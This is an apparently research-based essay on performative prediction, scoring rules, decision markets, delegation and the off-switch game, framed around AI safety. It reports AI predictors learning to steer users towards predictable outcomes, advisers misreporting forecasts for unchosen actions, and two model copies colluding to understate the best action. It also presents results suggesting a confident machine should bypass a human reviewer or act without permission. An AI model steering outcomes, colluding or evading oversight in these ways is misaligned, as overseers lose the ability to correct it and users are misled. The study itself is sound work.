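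They also limit how wrong the best report can be. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the distance between the report and 50%. In the example above, this limit is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which equals the error of the 85% report. No report is more than 50 points from 50%, so with this slope the error is at most 15 points. This maximum depends on the scoring rule, and the same calculation for the log score gives about 7 points.

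With only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can make the error as small as they like, but only by using a rule that punishes mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. The ratio between these penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. A model trained this way might predict very poorly at the probabilities where mistakes are punished lightly. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so choosing a rule for the bank would mean choosing whether the bank will probably fail or probably survive.

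With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given maximum slope. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for forecasts over five outcomes and found the report with the best Brier score for each. They abandoned 52 runs that took too long. In the other 948, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. Because the functions were random, the average doesn't indicate how far off real forecasts would be, but it does show that large errors don't require a specially contrived example.

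Boeken and colleagues prove a more general impossibility result and suggest removing the variance from the score. Suppose a forecaster announces 85% for 200 similar events and 149 of them happen. The person paying squares the difference between 85% and the observed 74.5%, then subtracts a small correction for chance. The penalty is about 0.010. A forecaster who announced 70% would average a penalty of zero. The forecaster no longer gains by making events more predictable, so honest reporting is again the best strategy. But the method needs repeated outcomes, and a particular bank fails only once. It would also give all three of the bank's fixed points the same score, so it wouldn't help to save the bank.

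Another approach is to penalize forecasters who are caught misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits that are more likely to catch a report the further it is from the original probability. With the numbers used above, an expected penalty equal to the square of that distance lowers the best report from 85% to about 74%, and a penalty ten times as heavy lowers it to 70.6%. No finite penalty lowers it all the way to the original 70%, because the expected penalty for a very small deviation is almost zero. The only exception is an event whose original probability is exactly 50%.

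Paying the forecaster a flat fee and then auditing the forecast works in Chan's model, because the forecaster can no longer gain from the outcome and risks only a penalty from the audit. Chan admits that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm. The audit also requires someone to find out what the right forecast was, and anyone who could do that in advance would have little need for the forecaster.

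### From a better score to a steered world

All these results assume a forecaster that finds the report with the best expected score. The argument that AI predictors would steer the world must show that they would do this. Its premises are that a predictor's outputs can influence events, that a capable predictor will model this influence, and that its training or its search for an answer will reward it for using the influence. If these hold, the predictor would choose outputs that make the world easier to predict. Hudson (2024) gives the extreme case in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

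Only some predictors can influence the events they predict. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of stock forecasts, which can move prices by changing how people trade. A model that answers one person's question about the weather can't change the weather. The gain from steering events shrinks quickly as influence weakens, so the argument applies mainly to forecasts that many people, or one powerful person, act on.

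A system that can predict how voters or investors respond to news could presumably predict how they respond to forecasts. Language models are much worse at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found almost no correlation, across nine tests of behaviour, between how a model said it would behave and how it did behave. But predicting the effect of announcing a forecast of 85% takes little self-knowledge, because the uncertain part is how readers will react.

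The claim that training rewards influence is the weakest, because the usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't reward it. Gradient descent adjusts a model in small steps, each of which slightly reduces its error on known outcomes. If the announced forecast is 85% and the event then happens 74.5% of the time, each step takes those outcomes as given and moves the forecast down towards 74.5%, without accounting for the fact that the higher forecast made the event more predictable. Like the lender's retraining, these corrections lead to a fixed point, here 70%.

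Oesterheld and colleagues explain that other training methods, using the same Brier score, lead to 85%. A developer could have the model try different forecasts, record each one's score, and make the high-scoring forecasts more common. Announcing 70% would lose 0.210 on average and announcing 85% would lose 0.201, so the model would drift towards 85%. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), work this way. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a predictor will be honest. That depends just as much on whether training holds the outcome fixed when it compares forecasts.

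Hudson simulated a user who chose among eight actions based on a model's forecasts, and deliberately trained the models so that they could gain from influencing the choice. The models became more accurate about the action the user took because they pushed the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions fell, and the benefit to the user stopped growing early. The experiment shows that models can learn to steer when training rewards it, but it can't show how often this would happen by accident, because Hudson built in the reward.

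### Effects, incentives and goals

A predictor can affect events without any incentive to do so. The hospital model's 10% survival forecast kept doctors from treating patients, but the model was no better calibrated as a result. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar effect when they trained a language model on a record of its own behaviour. The model learned to make some narrow predictions about itself, but the training also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict. Nobody showed that the model gained anything from the change.

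*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) divides incentives more finely. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would teach the behaviour to a system with enough capacity and experience, and it is pursued if the system behaves that way. In the example with the 85% report, the incentive is present under the Brier score, but gradient descent does not reveal it.

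A system with the goal of a better score would look for new ways to get one, perhaps by persuading an editor to print its forecasts on the front page, but a model that has merely drifted to 85% might do nothing else unusual. Evidence that a predictor benefits from its influence therefore does not yet show that it is scheming to get more.

### Four ways the reward could get in

Hudson lists four pathways that could reveal the incentive if ordinary training hides it: search, selection between models, generalisation, and developing powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

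Search is the most direct way for a predictor to end up steering events. A system might generate several candidate forecasts, estimate the score each would earn, and output the best. It will choose the honest forecast if it uses the same estimate of the event's probability for every candidate, but it will choose 85% if it re-estimates that probability based on how people would react to each one. Karnofsky's short program for a tool left open a very similar choice. Developers might write such a search themselves, or a model might learn to do it internally, which would be much harder to notice.

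Selection between models can favor those that steer events, even if no model understands its own influence. Suppose ten companies publish economic forecasts, and customers abandon those whose forecasts fail. A company whose forecasts happen to push the economy in a predictable direction will keep its customers, whether or not anyone there knows why. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a related problem in contests that reward the top rank. A forecaster who treats an uncertain election as settled, and answers every related question accordingly, will usually do badly but has a better chance of coming first. This strategy doesn't require influencing events, and it is unclear whether current language models use it, but it also shows how picking winners can reward something other than honesty.

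Krueger and colleagues tested selection in 2020 with very small learners. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the right prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the random variation from the other at the next step. A learner could therefore make its next problem easier by accepting a larger error now. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never did this.

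The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often made the false prediction, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent. Each learner consisted of little more than two adjustable numbers and had no model of the future. The steering came from the copying process, which favoured learners that had made their own problem easier. A predictor doesn't always need to model its influence to exploit it, so the argument for steering can hold even where its claim about modelling is false.

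In another test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the algorithm to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always have defected. Yet Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without selection between learners. The algorithm usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated in the round before. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included that benefit. Setting a system to maximize only immediate reward does not guarantee that it will act as if the future doesn't matter.

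Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommended articles. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender became accurate sooner with population-based training than with ordinary training, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed faster. Population-based training caused this extra change only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level it caused less change than ordinary training. This fits the worry that more capable systems are better at finding such shortcuts, although a simulation with a one-layer network is weak evidence about today's models.

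### Language models

Developers now train language models specifically to forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. They used five proper scoring rules as rewards, and all five improved the model's Brier score. In theory these rules reward honesty equally, but the resulting models were not equally well calibrated. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was about 4 percentage points with the log score and nearly 10 with the worst of the five.

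The model was trained with a form of policy gradient, which can reward influence. It didn't here because the events were already over. The model saw only information from before each event, and the process that recorded the outcome never saw the forecast. Turtel and colleagues also had the model make eight forecasts per question and compared them against the same outcome. Even with live events, this comparison would give little reward for influence, since all eight forecasts would have the same outcome. The danger would be greater if each forecast had its own audience and its own outcome, for example if a company showed different forecasts to different customers and rewarded the model for the ones that came true.

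The remaining problem is how a model generalises from its training. One model might learn to report its best estimate of what will happen, while another learns to report whatever will score best. The two give identical answers about events that are already over, so testing on past questions can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only after deployment, when a forecast can affect the outcome. One might then give a probability of 70% and the other 85%. Training on past events neither favours nor penalises the second kind of model.

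A scoring rule can't close this gap by itself, because it works only while someone scores the predictions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly distinguishes rewarding honest forecasts from getting a model to answer honestly in deployment, where its answers may bring neither reward nor punishment.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five leading models predicted how well ideas for machine-learning experiments would work, including ideas they had written themselves. Their forecasts for their own ideas were no more optimistic than other models' forecasts for those ideas. This is mildly reassuring about bias, but the results were already known, so a forecast couldn't have changed them, and the experiments don't show whether a predictor would steer events when it could gain by doing so.

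An experimenter could test for steering directly by asking a model for two forecasts of the same event, one to be kept sealed and one to be published. A difference between them would not by itself show dishonesty, because publishing a forecast can change the true probability, and an honest forecaster would allow for that. The experimenter would also need to know the reaction function, which describes how the published forecast changes that probability. This is easy with simulated readers and much harder with real ones.

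## Forecasts used to choose between actions

A forecast often changes events by changing what somebody decides to do, which can make the forecast wrong. One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each decision the person might make. Each forecast then assumes a particular decision, so the person's reaction can't make it wrong.

For the school counsellors' students in the earlier example, a pair of conditional forecasts can be right even though no single forecast could be. After the counsellors read "75% with help, 55% without", the number for whichever option they choose is still correct. Climate scientists similarly forecast global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

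Boeken and colleagues prove that correct conditional forecasts always exist if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both. A bank run doesn't meet the first condition. A newspaper could print the risk of a run with and without central bank intervention, but depositors who read the forecast may withdraw their money whatever the central bank does.

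The actions also have to be specific. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how lunch would turn out at each nearby restaurant, without naming the dishes. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy one restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, so the forecast can again influence its own outcome.

### The forecasts nobody can check

The diner eats only one lunch, so nobody finds out if an adviser is wrong about the other restaurants. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed how an adviser could profit from this. In their example, which Hudson retells, action 1 leads to the good outcome with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast and pays the adviser by the log score of that forecast (less negative is better).

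| | Honest adviser | Adviser who understates action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast for action 1** | 50% | 20% |
| **Forecast for action 2** | 25% | 25% |
| **Action taken** | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected log score** | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |
| **Real chance of the good outcome** | 50% | 25% |

The dishonest adviser earns more, and the decision maker's chance of success halves. Comparing forecasts with outcomes wouldn't expose the adviser, because action 2 succeeds one time in four, as the adviser forecast.

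Hudson also gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. If the unit asks for a single number, the forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care.

Suppose the unit instead asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the option with the lower forecast risk. If the forecasts are honest, the unit gives the extra care and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the forecaster instead puts the risk with extra care above 90%, the unit withholds the care because it looks harmful, and seventy more of every hundred patients die. The forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.09, because a 90% death rate is easier to predict than a 20% one.

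An adviser has a reason to lie only when the result of the best action is harder to predict than that of another action. This can happen when the best action is a new drug or a risky operation, since their results are often uncertain.

Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the score can't remove the conflict when there is one adviser, the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, and the score is symmetric. A symmetric score stays the same if the outcomes or actions swap labels, so it takes no account of which outcome the decision maker wants. No such score can make honesty about the chosen action strictly the best policy while also ensuring that lies about the other actions never benefit the adviser.

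An example with two outcomes shows why. A symmetric score gives an accurate forecast of 25% the same reward, on average, as an accurate forecast of 75%. If the score also strictly rewards accuracy, it must give an accurate forecast of 50% a lower average reward than either. The adviser therefore does better when the decision maker takes the 25% action instead of the 50% action, and can bring this about by understating the probability for the 50% action. Replacing the score with a flat fee would remove this incentive, but also any reward for accuracy.

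Boeken and colleagues show that if the decision maker responds to forecasts in some way other than choosing the action that looks best, the highest-scoring report may be false even about the action taken.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders bet on the outcome of each possible action, the decision maker uses the final prices to choose one, and the organiser cancels bets on the actions not taken. A market has many advisers, so the impossibility result for a single adviser doesn't directly apply.

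A market that pays traders for improving on the previous forecast has much the same problem, though. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is that solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind has a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is really one third.

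If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, the organiser cancels the solar bets, and the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The trader knew that solar was the worse investment and could profit from this knowledge only by getting the company to invest in solar.

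### Leaving some of the choice to chance

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the decision maker choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken. The decision maker then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the action taken. A forecast for an action with a one-in-ten chance is scored only when that action is taken, but its score is then multiplied by ten, so every forecast has an average weight of one.

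In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest adviser would now expect a total score of −1.255, made up of −0.693 for action 1 and −0.562 for action 2. Understating action 1's probability as 20% would lower the expected total to −1.479, whichever action the false report made more likely to be chosen. The adviser can still influence the choice, but doing so doesn't raise its expected score.

Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action requires every action to have some chance of being chosen, including the terrible ones. If the intensive-care unit withheld the extra care from a random 1% of the patients described above, ten in every thousand would go without it, and nine of them would die instead of two. With a smaller probability, fewer patients would die but the payments would have to be larger, because the score is multiplied by a million when an action with a one-in-a-million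 chance is chosen. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that moves this financial risk from the market's organiser to a third party.

Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action just because a random draw selected it. If the adviser expects the hospital to ignore such a draw, the incentive to lie returns. Very small probabilities also require enormous amounts of training data, because the data would almost never include the result of the rare action. Randomising is much more attractive when nobody knows which of two treatments is better, and hospitals already do it in clinical trials.

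### Paying the adviser in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the choice deterministic and give up the symmetric score. The decision maker gives the adviser a share in the result that pays, say, $1 per unit of utility, which measures how much the decision maker values an outcome. If the good outcome has a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, the share's expected value is 50 cents under action 1 and 25 cents under action 2, so the adviser recommends action 1.

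The decision maker can also sell shares in the project to find out how well the adviser expects it to go. If the prices of a hundred shares rise from one cent to a dollar, an adviser who expects each share to pay 50 cents will buy about fifty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments which always lead an adviser to recommend the best action can strictly reward honesty about that action's expected utility, but not about anything else that might happen. Suppose a hospital values recovery at 1, survival with a disability at 0.5 and death at 0. One operation leaves 90% of patients disabled, while 5% recover and 5% die. Another leaves 10% disabled, while 45% recover and 45% die. Both have an expected utility of 0.5, so these payments can't reward the adviser for revealing which operation is riskier. A bonus for revealing it would give the adviser a reason to recommend whichever operation was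 easier to predict.

Boeken and colleagues found an exception to Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem. If the decision maker knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount, it can add a bonus for accuracy no larger than that amount. The bonus rewards an accurate forecast of the recommended action's results but is too small to change the recommendation. The theorem rules this out in general because two actions may be almost equally good, and then even a tiny bonus could change which one is recommended.

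Someone also has to measure the utility. Hudson objects that people find it very hard to specify what they value, and that an outcome might change their values or their ability to report them. If patients' satisfaction ratings determine the adviser's pay, the adviser benefits from anything that raises the ratings, even if the patients are no better off. This is a serious problem for AI safety because an AI system trained this way has an incentive to favor some outcomes over others, which people wanted to avoid by asking it only for forecasts.

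With several advisers, none can be allowed to hold a position that pays when the project fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a case in which one adviser knows the best action and receives a share of the result, while another only forecasts what that action will lead to and receives a Brier score. The forecaster has no reason to distort the forecast because it can't change the choice, but the hospital still has to pay the first adviser by utility.

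### Setting advisers against each other

Hudson's solution uses two or more advisers and a symmetric score, so nobody has to quantify utility. With two advisers, each receives their own score minus the other's. An easy-to-predict action raises both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged, so neither adviser gains by steering the decision maker towards it.

The decision maker also needs a rule for disagreements. In the main version of Hudson's mechanism, the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action counts. Applied to Othman and Sandholm's example with the log score, this gives the following results for advisers A and B:

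| What the advisers do | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A puts action 1 at 20%, B is honest | 1 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Both put action 1 at 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A puts action 2 at 60%, B is honest | 2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Hudson's proof concerns equilibria, in which neither adviser can gain by changing their own report alone. In equilibrium, both advisers must expect a score of exactly zero, since anyone who expected less could copy the other's forecasts and get zero. If the decision maker takes a bad action that appears better than the best one really is, an adviser can score above zero by forecasting the bad action honestly, without changing the choice. If both advisers understate the best action, either can score above zero by forecasting it honestly, which gets the decision maker to take it. So neither situation can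 be an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and both advisers forecast it honestly.

Taking the more favourable of two forecasts prevents one adviser from blocking a good action with a false warning that nobody will test. Averaging the forecasts also works with two advisers, under a mild condition on the decision maker's preferences. With three or more advisers, averaging can fail because they may all understate the value of the best action so much that no single adviser can raise the average enough to get it chosen.

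Advisers gain nothing by lying about the actions not taken, but they have no strict reason to be exactly right about them. A very large error is risky because the other adviser might gain by getting that action chosen. Hudson also shows that a decision maker can search a long list of actions by repeatedly asking which half contains the better option, so a million possible plans would take about twenty comparisons.

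### When the advisers know different things

The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. Suppose that action 2 has a 25% chance of success, but B honestly believes it has a 60% chance. A knows the true chance and forecasts 25%, but the decision maker follows the more favourable forecast and takes action 2. A could get action 1 chosen by exaggerating its chances, but then A would lose a little instead of gaining 0.25 points from B's mistake.

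Hudson argues that the choice is usually still nearly optimal when the errors are small, and that differences in knowledge matter less when both forecasts come from the same model. That seems reasonable, although two copies of a model also tend to miss the same things.

Hudson tested the idea in the simulation described earlier, where ordinary models learned to push a user towards predictable actions. The simulation had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. The user had random preferences and was more likely to take actions that looked better, but didn't always take the best-looking one. Hudson also trained models with the zero-sum score, either against an identical copy or against a slightly different forecast from the same network with some units randomly switched off. Both versions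 became more accurate about all eight actions, and their users' results kept improving after those of the ordinary models' users had levelled off.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer the user. Competition between identical copies reduced the steering about as well as removing the reward for it, which makes sense because the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and further. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule or averaged the forecasts. However, the simulation is tiny, and randomly switching off units to vary the forecasts is a weak test of competition between advisers who know different things.

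Collusion is a more basic worry. The two scores always add up to zero, so the advisers can't both earn more by cooperating. But if both understate action 1, each has an expected score of zero, the same as if both had been honest. Either could gain 0.22 by deviating alone, and an adviser who cared only about the score would do so. Two copies of a model that favoured action 2 for some other reason could get it chosen without losing any points. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that Othman and Sandholm's analysis also assumes that advisers have no direct interest in the decision.

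If the intensive-care unit used two such models, both might put the risk of death with extra care above 90%. The doctors would still make every decision, but the forecasts would in effect determine that nobody got the extra care. The unit's records would show a 90% forecast for untreated patients and a matching death rate. No outcomes would contradict the false forecast for extra care, because no patient would have received that care.

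## When to take advice and when to delegate

The advisers in the previous section cared only about their scores, but many advisers also care about the decision. A financial adviser who earns commission, for example, would like customers to invest a little more than is good for them. Such an adviser usually knows more than the customer. The customer can ignore the adviser, hear the advice and then choose, or delegate the choice to the adviser. Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, and in their standard model, delegation does better than most people would expect.

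### Why biased advice is vague

Suppose the best amount for a customer to invest is between $0 and $100,000, with every amount equally likely. Only the adviser knows this amount, but the adviser always wants the customer to invest $10,000 more. If $100,000 counts as 1, the adviser's bias, b, is 0.1, and each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount invested and the amount that would suit them best.

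If the customer believed every figure, the adviser would add $10,000 to the truth. A customer who expected this would subtract $10,000, so the adviser would add $20,000, and so on. The customer therefore can't believe any exact figure, but Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that an adviser can still credibly reveal which of several ranges the truth lies in.

With a bias of $10,000, the adviser can credibly report at most two ranges, below $30,000 and above it. The customer invests the midpoint of whichever range the adviser names, $15,000 or $65,000. When the best amount is exactly $30,000, the adviser wants $40,000 invested, which is equally far from both midpoints. For any lower amount the adviser prefers $15,000, and for any higher amount $65,000, so the adviser has no reason to lie about the range. The lower range shrinks as the bias grows. Once the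 bias reaches $25,000, that range disappears and the adviser can't credibly reveal anything.

### Delegation beats advice

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compares the customer's options in this model. A customer who decides alone invests $50,000. One who delegates always ends up with the adviser's favourite amount. The average losses are:

| | Bias of $10,000 (b = 0.1) | Bias of $30,000 (b = 0.3) |
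|---|---|---|
| **Decide alone** | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| **Hear the best credible advice, then choose** | 0.031 | 0.083 (no advice is credible) |
| **Delegate** | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| **Delegate with an upper limit** | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the smaller bias, delegating costs a third as much as listening. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If the adviser can credibly distinguish N ranges, advice costs the customer

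1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

Delegation gives the customer a loss of b². When there are two or more ranges, the second part of the formula is already at least b², so in this model delegation is better for the customer whenever advice carries any information. It is also better for biases between $25,000 and about $28,900, where the adviser can't tell the customer anything believable but still makes better choices than an uninformed customer would.

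Keeping the final decision can make the advice worse, so it is not always the cautious option. The adviser knows that the customer would use an exact figure to invest less than the adviser wants, and so doesn't give one. A customer who delegates accepts a small error every time but gets the full benefit of the adviser's knowledge.

The customer can do better still by setting a limit and letting the adviser choose freely below it. Bengt Holmström worked out in 1977 that the best limit in this case is the top of the scale minus the bias, which is $90,000 for the smaller bias and $70,000 for the larger. With the larger bias, the limit makes delegation the best option instead of the worst, but the customer has to know the bias to set the limit correctly.

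Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, extended the comparison beyond this example and found that delegating is better than taking advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto, like the doctor's power to cancel the software's transfer order in the hospital example, typically makes the decision maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser who expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever will get past it, so the proposals reveal less.

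These comparisons assume that the customer recognizes the adviser's bias and corrects for it. Ottaviani also considers naive customers, who follow advice exactly and whom the adviser can't identify. If half the customers are naive, the adviser can overstate every figure by $20,000. The other half subtract $20,000 and learn the true figure, but the naive ones invest $20,000 too much and lose 0.04, four times their loss under delegation. If only one customer in ten is naive, the overstatement grows to $100,000, because the adviser has to exaggerate more to move the average investment. An AI system that gives the same advice to millions of people might similarly benefit careful users and harm trusting ones.

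### Unknown bias and rare disasters

The case for delegation is strongest when the agent's bias is small and known, losses are bounded, and the decision maker can undo mistakes. AI systems often don't meet these conditions.

People may not know how biased an AI system is. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models users who underestimate an AI's bias and also expect it to share their tastes more than it does. If the bias is $30,000 and the customer thinks it is $15,000, the customer expects a loss of 0.023 from delegating, but the actual loss is 0.090. The customer therefore delegates and does worse than by choosing alone.

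The model also assumes that the adviser is always off by the same modest amount. Suppose software with a bias of $10,000 has a fault that makes one order in a thousand $500,000 too large. The average loss from delegation rises from 0.010 to 0.035. That is worse than the 0.031 from listening to advice, because a customer who only listens would never invest more than $65,000. An upper limit of $90,000 would also have blocked the faulty order. This is a good reason to restrict what an acting system can do, even when it performs well on average.

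An adviser might also be hostile. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that aims either to help or to do harm, when the person consulting it can't tell which. In the paper's example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient correctly is worth 1, treating one wrongly is worth -1, and not treating one is worth 0. The AI learns an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how many in each group need treatment. At best, the attribute picks out exactly the patients who need it, the AI reports this, and the average value is 0.4 per patient.

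At worst, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the medical records, which are the only check available. The doctors then treat the entire larger group, none of whom benefit, and the result is −0.6 even though the AI has made no decisions. Someone weighing just these two extremes should consult the AI only if the chance that its goal is to help is above 60%.

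Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI gets only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. It can then cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. It can't get the other 99% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, and the records show that fewer than half do. The same limit keeps a helpful AI from doing much good. Taking the final decision away from the AI doesn't provide this protection, because the doctors already make that decision.

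### Delegating one kind of decision or all of them

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat delegation as a gamble on an agent's uncertain values, accuracy and reach (the options and problems it has access to). They prove that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values are almost perfectly aligned with their own. This means that once the person learned the agent's beliefs and values, they would have to agree with how it ranks any two acts.

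Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less, but the person still has to weigh the agent's knowledge against its bias. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob gets to learn one amount that isn't in the box. If he shared Alice's aims, she would average 2.33 by letting him choose. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Because of this bias, she averages only 1.92 when he chooses, slightly less than if she always opened the box.

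In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but greater reach. Alice has three boxes, only one of which is worth opening on average, and earns 0.67 per box. Bob has the same three boxes plus two better ones, and earns 1.90. Alice would still earn more by delegating to Bob even if he kept 1 from each box. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that greater reach can also make outcomes much worse if it gives the agent access to worse options. For an AI system, reach might mean a bank account or the ability to negotiate at high speed, and the same access usually provides both good and bad options.

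A person could delegate to an agent repeatedly and watch the results to learn whether it deserves authority. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning method found the right policy this way. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It works for sorting email, where a bad week does little harm, but not for a decision that can be made only once.

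### When should a machine ask first?

A machine with the power to act can also consult a person first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to do this. The machine in the paper can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve the objective while it is off. The paper instead considers a machine that aims at whatever is good for the person but isn't sure what that is.

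Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the machine doesn't know which value it has. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the act is good, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person allows the good acts and stops the bad ones. The machine therefore does best by asking and leaving its off switch alone.

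If the person makes the wrong call at a rate e in both directions, asking is worth 6 − 14e. Above an error rate of about 43%, human review is worse than doing nothing. The limit becomes much stricter as the act becomes more likely to be good:

| Chance the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which asking is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
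| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A machine that is 99% sure it is right should bypass a reviewer who errs 5% of the time, provided its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But if the machine is 99% sure and the real chance is 60%, it will bypass the reviewer when it most needs correcting, which turns an average gain of 5.3 into an average loss of 2.

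Making a machine less certain can give it more reason to accept oversight, but a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants will ask for approval when it should act, or fail to recognise which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions available to the machine, so it may be harder to give very capable systems an incentive to accept oversight without making them less useful.

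People's error rates vary with the stakes, and the original game assumes that people err less often when the stakes are higher. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of human error and any machine beliefs, and found that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics. Experiments would be needed to show whether actual reviewers stay within the limits in the table.

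The game also ignores the time and delay that each review involves. If these reduce the payoff by 1 per review, the 43% limit falls to 36%. The game further assumes that the person is the machine's only source of information about what is good. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and only then decide. Most importantly, the game leaves out the problem that makes the financial adviser's advice vague, because the machine has no aims that conflict with the person's.

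### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

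| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to agree on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an assistant should sometimes act without permission, even when its goals exactly match the user's and the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would rise to 2.

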